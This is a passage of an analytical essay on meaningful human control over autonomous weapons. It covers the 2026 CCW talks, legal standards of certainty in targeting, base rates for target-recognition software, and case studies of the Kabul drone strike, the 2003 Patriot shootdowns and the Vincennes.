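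The boundaries of such a weapon will not always be clear. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari pointed out that earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors and launchers, one device may find a target, a second confirm it and a third fire, and their roles can change during a battle. Sari thought that devices that aren't weapons might count as parts of one because they could feed data into an attack, in which case anyone who has to understand the weapon would also have to understand the network.

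### Two more years

The CCW's members met in November for the Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on this basis. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Press reports from the conference said about 100 states wanted binding rules. The ICRC cited the 163 states that had voted in a General Assembly committee in October to call for negotiations on an instrument, but that vote was not limited to CCW members.

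Majority support was not enough, and early on Saturday 21 November the members agreed that the GGE would develop an instrument by consensus within two years. A News reported that the group may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

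The Guardian's account of the states' positions, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, divides them roughly as follows.

- **Russia** resisted a mandate for a binding treaty. Diplomats accused its delegation of dragging out the talks in bad faith, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that its procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.
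- **The United States** also opposed a binding treaty, but diplomats said that it looked for a statement everyone could accept.
- **Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye** preferred a non-binding agreement.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** wanted a treaty within a year.
- **China, Iran and Ukraine** were among the states that supported a new protocol or said they were ready to.

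The News International also listed Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. In September, Russia had accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to decide on the "forms and methods" of control themselves. Under this approach, the only common limit on flexibility is existing law as each state understands it.

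### Crootof's floor

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that the phrase had won broad support partly because nobody had agreed on what it required. She saw benefits in leaving it imprecise, but proposed a minimum standard that every interpretation should meet.

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A rule is easier to follow and enforce, but a driver may break it without endangering anyone, or obey it and still drive too fast for an icy road. A standard can apply to vehicles invented after it was written. Crootof treated meaningful human control as a standard for a quickly changing technology, and states have to adopt that standard by consensus. Governments that could never agree on a list of permitted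 weapons may agree on a standard and work out its content later.

The danger is that states never work out what meaningful human control means, or that they reach opposite interpretations. Crootof proposed a minimum based on existing humanitarian protections, under which no interpretation of the term should undermine distinction, proportionality or precautions.

The floor clearly excludes a person who presses a button when a light comes on, because that person cannot apply any of the three duties. The floor can also be a reason against requiring more human control. Suppose a navy had to have a sailor approve every shot at incoming missiles, and the delay regularly let missiles through to hit a nearby hospital ship. An interpretation that required such approval would leave the people the law protects worse off.

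Crootof's proposal resembles the information condition in that both take their content from existing law, and it has the same weakness. A minimum standard based on existing law is only as firm as the agreement about what that law requires, and there is little agreement on this point. All the main military powers in Geneva said they accepted existing law, but they disagreed about its requirements. The ICRC held that existing law already requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in a specific attack. Israel held that the law does not require a human determination at all.

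The minimum standard Crootof proposed also cannot satisfy people who want human control for its own sake, because on its own it would not forbid an army to leave killing to a machine that never broke the law. However, Crootof left room for governments to set a stricter requirement.

### A strict default with listed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed "if-then" rules in their 2019 paper for ICRAC and developed the idea in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They wanted to state in advance what control is for, how much of it applies by default, and who may allow less.

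The scheme turns their three functions of human control into roles that people must fill in every use of a weapon. A "fail-safe actor" helps keep a malfunction from causing an indiscriminate attack. An "accountability attractor" is involved enough that a court could hold that person responsible if the attack is a crime. A "moral agency enactor" makes the decisions that a machine should not make.

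The amount of control that these roles require can vary, and Amoroso and Tamburrini again described it with Sharkey's levels. They proposed that the strictest levels apply to every weapon by default. They argued that people do not know enough about how autonomous weapons will behave in war, and should not relax control until they have reason to think that doing so is safe.

States may depart from the default only through an international agreement that lists the excepted weapons and uses. The agreement must express their shared conviction that a lower level of control would still preserve all three roles for those weapons and uses.

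Missile defence is the obvious candidate. A crew supervising a ship's gun can act as a fail-safe by switching it off. The officer who activates the gun can answer for that decision, and if it fires only at munitions, no machine is deciding whether to kill a particular person. With a weapon that searches for soldiers in a town, people would probably be unable to fill any of these three roles. The Harpy, which searches for radars for hours, is a harder case. Its users might be accountable for launching it, but they may be unable to stop it if the radar it finds is on the roof of a clinic.

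The differentiated scheme is more demanding than the American formula mainly because a state that wants to use less human control has to persuade the others first. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon judges what is appropriate, and other governments can only complain. The CCW's consensus rule now favours whichever state wants the fewest restrictions, because it can block new ones. If a strict default were already in force, any state could use the rule to block a new exception, which would favour caution.

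But governments would first have to adopt the default, and the states that cut "predictable" from a non-binding report are unlikely to agree to it. Many navies would also be in breach from the first day unless the initial list included their existing defences. Negotiators would therefore have to draw up the list at the same time as the default, and each state would try to add its own weapons. Nobody can tell the level of control by looking at a weapon, either. The Phalanx gun looks the same whether a sailor controls it directly or has switched it to automatic.

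### Does flexible wording permit anything?

Austria warned in September that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. The phrases governments have chosen support this concern. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" imply that the human involvement required varies, but do not specify how. Two governments could use a weapon in opposite ways and each claim that it had involved people appropriately, and a third government that objected would have no text to cite.

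Defenders of flexible wording can answer, as Scharre did for his own principle, that the law of war already depends on similar words, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. The comparison is partly convincing, but a commander judging whether harm is "excessive" knows to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and "appropriate" comes with no such comparison. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions are also flexible, but they give more guidance because they direct a commander to ask whether the people involved know enough to judge that the attack is lawful.

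The other defence is that a vague text is the best available politically, because states would not agree to precise wording. Much of what happened in 2026 supports this. The most exact restriction in the drafts, which limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, was removed before the last session. The wording on the number of engagements was challenged during that session, and the requirements of predictability and reliability had been dropped by its end. The remaining text was general enough for Austria and Russia to adopt together, and In den Bosch could fairly say that governments had never before agreed on so much.

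Yet vague wording has achieved less than its defenders claim. The report is not binding, Türkiye stated for the record that it creates no new obligations, and two months later the same states could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it. Most of the states that refused precise rules also refused binding ones, however they were worded. Advocates of strict wording may therefore have given up detail to win over governments that did not intend to be bound.

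Some states could agree on a precise treaty even if others refused. The treaty that bans antipersonnel mines is precise, and most states joined it, although the United States, Russia and China did not. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW, after consensus within the CCW had produced only restrictions. Docherty told the November conference that treaties can take as little as 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. A precise treaty among willing states would not bind the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons, but it might make some uses harder for them to justify, as the mine ban did.

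In September, the ICRC offered a compromise that neither side has really answered. Every user of an autonomous weapon would have to limit its targets, area, duration and scale, and be able to switch it off, but the text would not specify the figures. A ship's captain and an army commander could set very different limits, but both would have to set some, and an investigator could later ask what they were and why they were chosen. This is probably as precise as a rule covering such varied weapons can be, and it is much more precise than the word "appropriate".

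## How much information is enough

A captain who has to set limits on a weapon must know something about where it will operate and what it might hit. ICRAC asked for full awareness of the target area, Article 36 asked for adequate information, and Horowitz and Scharre wanted each person to know enough to judge whether their own action is lawful. These standards can lead to different decisions about the same attack.

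Suppose an informant reports that fighters are storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. A drone crew watches the front of the building for six hours and sees men carry in long crates. A planning officer approves the target, a commander orders the strike, and a pilot receives the coordinates and an assurance that the building holds rockets. Nobody has seen the yard behind the warehouse, where a watchman may live with his family.

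Requiring full awareness would rule out the strike, because that requirement extends to the yard, which is part of the target area. Article 36's test allows some gaps in knowledge, but the pilot must know why the building was identified as a target, and so must be told about the informant and the crates. Horowitz and Scharre would let the pilot rely on the planners for that, unless the pilot sees something that contradicts the plan. The commander, who orders the strike as a whole, needs some idea of who is in the yard to weigh the expected harm.

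A pilot who knows only that competent planners approved the target could therefore meet Horowitz and Scharre's condition but not Article 36's. Neither condition specifies how sure the commander must be that the crates contain rockets rather than drainpipes. Horowitz and Scharre thought any fixed amount of information would be arbitrary, and left this question to the law of war.

### The duty to check and the rule on doubt

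The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds all states. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military.

"Feasible" is a narrower standard than "possible". A CCW protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, and Britain and several other states read Additional Protocol I the same way. If a second drone is free and the rockets will still be in the warehouse in an hour, the commander has to look at the yard. If the only other drone is protecting a convoy under fire, perhaps the commander does not have to.

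Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, describes the American standard for feasible precautions as one of due regard or diligence. She suggests that commanders consider both how long it would take to learn more and how long they have before the military advantage changes or the danger to their own forces becomes immediate.

If an attacker still doubts after checking whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to consider that person a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

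Taken literally, these articles would forbid an attack if there were any doubt. Michael Schmitt, a law professor, and Michael Schauss, an American military lawyer, reject that reading in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) because armed forces have always attacked some targets despite doubt. They found that the treaty's negotiators had left the necessary degree of certainty open. The conference did not adopt an Australian amendment that would have presumed a person to be a civilian until someone established otherwise. It also did not adopt a proposal by Belgium and Britain that the presumption last until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act.

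There is more agreement on the minimum. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in negotiating the treaty, write in their well-known commentary that attackers must act honestly on the information they have and not on "mere speculation". The American manual also forbids attacks based on speculation. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting goes further and asks for as much certainty as people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Those circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would probably cause to the attacker's own forces or to the people and objects the law protects.

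### What a reasonable attacker would have known

Lawyers usually test a commander's judgment by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. Under a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, which Schmitt and Schauss discuss, the presumption of civilian status applies when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

The best-known judicial answer comes from the Galić judgment of 2003. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, of crimes that included a campaign of sniping and shelling civilians. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They also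 held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant.

This test protects a commander from being judged in hindsight. If he had good reason to think the yard was empty, finding a family there later does not make his decision unlawful. But the test does not protect a commander who never asked about the yard when he could have learned who lived there with a phone call.

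It is less clear which information counts as available. In spring 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). Unnamed defence officials said the American government had intelligence that the building had become a school, but that the intelligence never reached the people who planned the strike (RecentlyHeard, *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, 2026).

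If the officials are right, each planner may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the file they had, even though their government held information showing it was wrong. The Galić test does not fit this case well because it was designed for judging one defendant. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target fits better, because searching its own records is usually feasible for a government.

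### How Britain and the United States read the rule

Under the British manual on armed conflict, a person of uncertain status is protected only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed information from all available sources. The manual adds that this rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar reservation when it joined the treaty. Schmitt and Schauss point out that the acceptable amount of doubt therefore depends partly on military needs. NATO's targeting doctrine presumes that objects are civilian in case of doubt but has no such presumption for people.

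The United States changed its position on the presumption of civilian status in July 2023. In the 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon had denied that customary law contained any such presumption. According to an article in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series on West Point's Articles of War blog, one reason the Pentagon gave was that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law. *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, published by Just Security, argued that the Pentagon had reached this view through fundamental legal errors, including improper citation of sources.

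The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the law did not prevent commanders from making timely decisions based on good-faith assessments.

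Voss doubts that the change affects how much evidence an attacker needs. Under the old wording, a stranger had no presumed status, but nobody could attack him without some evidence that he was a lawful target. He is now presumed to be a civilian, and the evidence needed to overcome that presumption seems to be the same. The difference may be psychological, since a commander who first assumes that a man is protected might pay more attention to reasons to doubt that he is a fighter.

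In another article on Articles of War, a military lawyer objected that he could not responsibly tell a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt without explaining how much certainty overcomes the presumption. There is almost always some doubt. Voss shows that the presumption is not new to American forces. The Army already applied it in practice, and in 1999 the United States ratified a CCW protocol on mines and booby traps that contains it for houses, schools and similar objects. But this doesn't settle how much certainty a commander needs to overcome the presumption.

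The revised manual instead lists four considerations: the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage. It does not explain how to weigh them. It requires an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military and refers to what is reasonable in the circumstances. Voss takes this to mean that the decision must be both sincere and reasonable. She notes that Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, thought the text allowed other readings, including a purely subjective one. On that reading, a careless but sincere commander would comply.

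National differences are also hard to study because armed forces keep their targeting procedures secret. In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on American, British and German practice, Marchant (2019) found that Britain was the most secretive of the three. She argued that better surveillance technology had raised expectations about verification over two decades but had not produced a clear standard that every state could meet.

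### Does "ensure" demand more than the law?

If "ensure" means guarantee, Horowitz and Scharre's condition would be stricter than any of these rules. But they also use the word "assess", which allows for honest mistakes, as the law does.

The duty to verify and the requirement of "sufficient" information still seem to differ when information is hard to get. The duty becomes less demanding if checking is difficult, but "sufficient" sounds like a fixed amount. Suppose the commander has no second drone and the fighters are about to move the rockets. He has done everything feasible and still knows nothing about the yard.

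The difficulty of checking further excuses him from doing so, but it doesn't make his evidence any stronger. The rule on doubt still applies after he has finished checking, so if he seriously doubts that the warehouse holds rockets, he must treat it as civilian. He must also use what he does know to estimate the civilian harm, and cannot assume that a yard he hasn't seen is empty.

The condition therefore seems to demand about as much as the law does. A drawback is that it also depends on how each country interprets the law. Under the British manual, danger to a commander's troops can make more doubt acceptable, so he would need less information to have meaningful control. ICRAC would probably not agree that such danger improves his control.

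### Proposals for a required degree of certainty

Armed forces sometimes specify how certain an attacker must be. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the American military required "positive identification", which it defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the Obama administration required that counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields be launched only with near certainty about the target and near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. Schmitt and Schauss regard these levels as policy, which a government can make stricter than the law.

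What the attacker has to be certain about also matters. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* describes a group of enemy fighters that may or may not include a particular man. If all of them are lawful targets, his possible absence does not make an attack on the group unlawful. A government that requires near certainty that he is present is making a policy choice.

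Scholars have tried to work out what the law itself should require. Corn borrowed a scale from the American constitutional law on searches, under which the police need stronger evidence for a greater intrusion. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his proposal, the standard depends on the type of target:

- reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and military equipment
- probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes
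- a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, for civilians who take a direct part in the fighting
- clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities

Adil Haque, another law professor, proposed a minimum standard of evidence for every attack on a person. The evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming any belief at all. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on what would happen if the attacker held fire. Haque gives the example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier needs the highest level of certainty that they are insurgents. He needs less if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if they seem about to attack many more. The required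 certainty rises steeply as the threat falls because Haque considers mistakenly killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

Schmitt and Schauss compare the two sides of the decision directly. In their view an attack is lawful, as far as identifying the target is concerned, if

V_DE × P_DE > V_UH × P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and P_DE is the chance of achieving it. V_UH is the value attached to the harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and P_UH is the chance of causing that harm. P_DE combines the chances that the attacker has identified the target correctly, that the weapon will destroy it, and that its destruction will produce the desired effect. Killing a commander, for example, achieves little if a deputy takes over the same day. Harm to civilians from an attack on a correctly identified target is a separate question of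 proportionality.

Their formula can allow an attack on a man who is probably a civilian. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to kill him whoever he is, and killing the right man would certainly have the desired effect. If p is the probability that he is the right man, the formula allows the attack when V_DE × p is greater than V_UH × (1 − p), so p must exceed V_UH ÷ (V_DE + V_UH). When the two values are equal, p must be above 50%. When the military value, V_DE, is three times V_UH, p only has to be above 25%.

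Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically and deliberately name no threshold. Even without numbers, though, any rule that lets a valuable enough target compensate for any amount of doubt will sometimes permit attacks on people who are probably civilians, and it is hard to see what the presumption of civilian status would then protect. Schmitt and Schauss accept a minimum, but it excludes only speculation. Haque's higher minimum, with a scale that rises above it, seems a better reading of Articles 50 and 52.

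The case against a fixed numerical threshold for certainty is strong for human commanders. They cannot measure their own certainty to the nearest 5%, and would soon learn to report whatever figure the rule required. A figure that suits a tank in open desert would be reckless for a van in a city. Voss thinks nobody could set the thresholds before an operation, because what is reasonable depends so heavily on the circumstances, and that in practice commanders judge by intuition and experience.

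Target-recognition software typically gives each object a score and accepts it as a target if the score is high enough. Somebody therefore has to choose a cut-off rather than rely on intuition, even if the law does not specify a number. Marchant's thesis is not about autonomous weapons, but it starts from the hypothesis that nobody can program a system to comply with the law until the standards for verification are clearer. With a higher cut-off, the software flags fewer civilian objects but misses more military ones. A cut-off that gives a commander enough certainty in one place may give far too little in another.

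### The same reading at sea and in a town

A hypothetical recogniser detects 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones as military. It examines 2,000 objects in a town, where 1 in 20 is military, and 2,000 at sea, where 19 in 20 are.

| | Town | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects present | 100 | 1,900 |
| Civilian objects present | 1,900 | 100 |
| Military objects flagged | 95 | 1,805 |
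| Civilian objects flagged | 95 | 5 |
| Chance that a flagged object is military | 50% | 99.7% |

The recogniser classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 objects correctly in each place, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But the town has so many civilian objects that the 5% it wrongly flags as military are as numerous as the military objects it correctly flags. If b is the share of objects that are military, the chance that a flagged object is military is 0.95b ÷ (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)).

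An officer in the town who attacks because of the flag alone is about as likely to be wrong as right. Haque's minimum would rule out such an attack, and under the British manual it would be hard to deny that the doubt was substantial. At sea, only about 1 flagged object in 360 is civilian, so the flag alone may be enough if the object is a small unmanned boat. If the object might be an airliner with 300 people aboard, the captain should still check its identification signal and the flight schedules.

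Better software would help, but the improvement would have to be large. For a flagged object in the town to be military 95% of the time, the recogniser could flag only about 0.26% of civilian objects, or 1 in 380, while still detecting 95% of the military ones. Adding a second recogniser with the original error rates would achieve the same result if both had to flag the object and their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would often be related, however. If both look for a warm engine and one wrongly flags a school bus, the other probably will too.

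The commander can also change the share of military objects among those the weapon encounters by choosing where it searches. Inside an enemy airfield, almost every large vehicle may be military, so the same recogniser becomes reliable there without a software change. The limits on search area that Article 36 and the ICRC want are therefore partly a way to make the weapon's readings more informative. They work only if the commander has good grounds to think few civilian objects are inside the boundary.

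A commander will rarely know exactly what share of the objects in an area are military targets. That share could fall within an hour if refugees start using a road, and an enemy can deliberately lower it by parking military lorries among civilian ones. But he doesn't need an exact figure to see that a flag from the recogniser is much weaker evidence of a target in a crowded market than in a minefield. He needs to know how the recogniser performs and roughly what else is around, and to understand that neither is much use without the other.

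### What to know about the weapon

An operator has to know more about a weapon that recognises targets than about a simple missile, for which the main facts are its range, its blast and what its seeker can lock on to.

The operator most needs to know both error rates. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missing a tank from attacking a bus, and a recogniser that flagged nothing in the town would still be 95% accurate. The operator also needs to know where the tests took place. Results from a desert range in clear weather are a poor guide to how the weapon will perform on a wet street at dusk, or against an enemy who has covered his vehicles with tarpaulin. An average over many conditions can hide one in which the weapon regularly fails.

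The number of tests matters too. Suppose a recogniser makes no mistakes in 59 independent trials with civilian vehicles. If its true error rate were 5%, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing this. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a mistake, in conditions like those where the weapon will be used. Nobody can run 300 realistic trials for every kind of street and weather, so some of the operator's knowledge will always be extrapolated from other conditions.

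To anticipate failures, an operator should also know which civilian objects look like the stored target, what the weapon does if it loses its signal or its view of the ground, and whether anyone has changed the software since the tests. For instance, if the weapon attacks the next best match after losing its target, the operator has to consider everything within the weapon's reach, not only the original target.

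An operator does not need to read a weapon's code to have enough information. A lieutenant can use a rifle well without knowing metallurgy if he knows how far it shoots and when it jams. But someone must turn the engineers' results into guidance that operators can use, such as a warning not to activate the weapon where there are buses. Those who launch the weapon lack the information to judge an attack, however carefully they study the target, if the manufacturer or the ministry keeps the failure conditions secret from them.

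### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack. American forces had followed the car for about eight hours. They believed the driver was working for Islamic State and that the car contained explosives.

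The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The New York Times used security camera footage to show that he had spent the day driving colleagues around and had filled containers with water to take home. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, admitted the strike was a mistake. He said his forces had acted on a standard of reasonable certainty and had not had time to study how people at the site normally behaved.

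Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He considered the team's conclusion wrong but not unreasonable given what they knew. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

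The team had far more time than a pilot or a ship's crew usually gets, but much of what they saw fitted an aid worker as well as a bomber. Either might pick up passengers, stop at several buildings and load heavy containers into a car. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the match with the intelligence was also weak evidence. The team seems to have counted eight hours of such observations as confirmation, but observations that are equally likely whether a man is guilty or innocent should not change anyone's opinion of him, however many there are.

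Officials made a similar mistake after the strike. They took a second, larger explosion as proof that the car had contained a bomb, but investigators later thought the explosion probably came from a propane tank in the courtyard.

More hours of the same video would probably not have saved the family. The team needed information that could help show whether Ahmadi was innocent, such as who owned the building he visited or who employed him. Said recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. He also wanted better information sharing within the teams and a review of how they check for civilians before a strike.

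The armed forces conducted Said's review internally and published only part of it, so his conclusion that the decision was reasonable deserves some caution. If he was right, the strike met the legal standard even though the team was wrong about the driver, the cargo and the people in the courtyard. Horowitz and Scharre would then have to accept that the team had enough information, or interpret "sufficient" more strictly than the Air Force interpreted the law. The stricter interpretation seems better, at least where there is time to look for evidence that could disprove the suspicion.

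## Whether fast or machine-fed decisions are informed and conscious

The Kabul team watched its target for eight hours, but an air defence crew may have a minute or less and gets nearly everything it knows about the target from a machine. Horowitz and Scharre thought that a decision made this way could still be informed and conscious. ICRAC asked for time to deliberate, and Sharkey argued that people in a hurry fall back on automatic reasoning, which tends to accept whatever a computer suggests. The disagreement is partly factual, and accidents and experiments provide some evidence on it.

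### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, while the crew of an American Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began to descend, a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

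So the crew had a classification, a failed identification check and a rule that covered the situation, which gave them more basis for a decision than a person who presses a button when a light comes on. But the classification was much weaker evidence than they knew. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado also met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

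The crew also lacked information that other people had. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted signal had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen had no cockpit warning of it.

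The board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that with the launchers on standby, the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to look again before it fired.

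The second look failed within about two weeks. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, found no ballistic missile, and hit an American Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

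The two shootdowns fail Horowitz and Scharre's conditions in different ways. The crew that shot down the Tornado consciously decided to fire, but they knew too little about the target and about how the computer classified it. In the F/A-18 case, the director gave the order that caused the shot without deciding to shoot. According to Hawley, the director either did not know what the order would do or forgot in the heat of the moment. Both cases would satisfy a rule that required only that a person act before a weapon fires.

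An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What Hawley concluded about training and supervision

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory what had caused the accidents. He worried that operators had paid too little attention to their displays and had trusted the automation absolutely. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the resulting study (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users). Researchers read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and observed training.

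The researchers found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made the Army more confident in it. Training consisted largely of drills with a known right answer, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Training had also not kept up as operators moved from controlling the system to supervising it, a shift that Bode and Watts later described in air defences generally.

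Hawley concluded that someone who accepts a machine's recommendations uncritically is not supervising it effectively. Ten years later he was more pessimistic, writing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. The general had described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and people find it very hard to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens.

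Hawley's study strongly supports the strict view of supervision. He was an insider who had warned the Army about the same problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the study starts from two accidents, so it will naturally find reasons for accidents. Hawley also did not want to abolish automatic defence. He thought a mass attack of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that supervised every shot too closely, and that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much.

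Hawley counted only 11 engagements by American units during the invasion, including both accidental attacks on friendly aircraft. Ding's study of software and military accidents, *Machine Failing* (2024), counted three incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which the pilot of an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft. The other nine engagements in Hawley's count hit ballistic missiles, and those decisions were also fast and relied on machines. Their success shows that a fast decision can be correct, but not that it was informed, because a crew that approved everything would have hit the same nine missiles.

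### People made the decision on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that could automate much of the work from tracking an aircraft to firing at it. But the crew themselves concluded that the aircraft was an attacking fighter, and they decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on the radar.

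The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. These showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Ding describes three explanations:

- **Expectation.** Investigators for the Navy and Congress blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that does not fit it.
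- **The display.** It did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, and may have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis, had argued for an indicator that would have shown the change directly.
- **A changed track number.** Aegis may have given the airliner a new number and its old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received data about the wrong aircraft.

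Ding thinks the display and information overload explain the mistake better than collective bias does. One would expect him to prefer this explanation, because his general thesis is that accidents like this begin with software designers who hear too little from users. Both explanations could be true, because a person who expects an attack is less likely to question a confusing display.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. They write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Ding's account supports the narrower claim that the altitude data were accurate. If the crew misread those data or looked at another aircraft's data, they never understood the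 machine's advice and so did not reject it.

The Vincennes case still counts against the view that a human decision, or a few more minutes, is enough. The decision to fire was presumably conscious, and the ship had the correct altitude, but it did not reach the people deciding in a form they could use. The Patriot crew believed a wrong label on a screen, and the officers of the Vincennes believed a wrong report from their colleagues. In both cases, somebody could have checked the label or report against other data, and it described the kind of attack the crew was there to prevent.

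### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents do not show how often people accept a machine's bad advice, because nobody records when a crew correctly ignores it. Experiments can measure this rate, although their conditions are usually much easier than combat.

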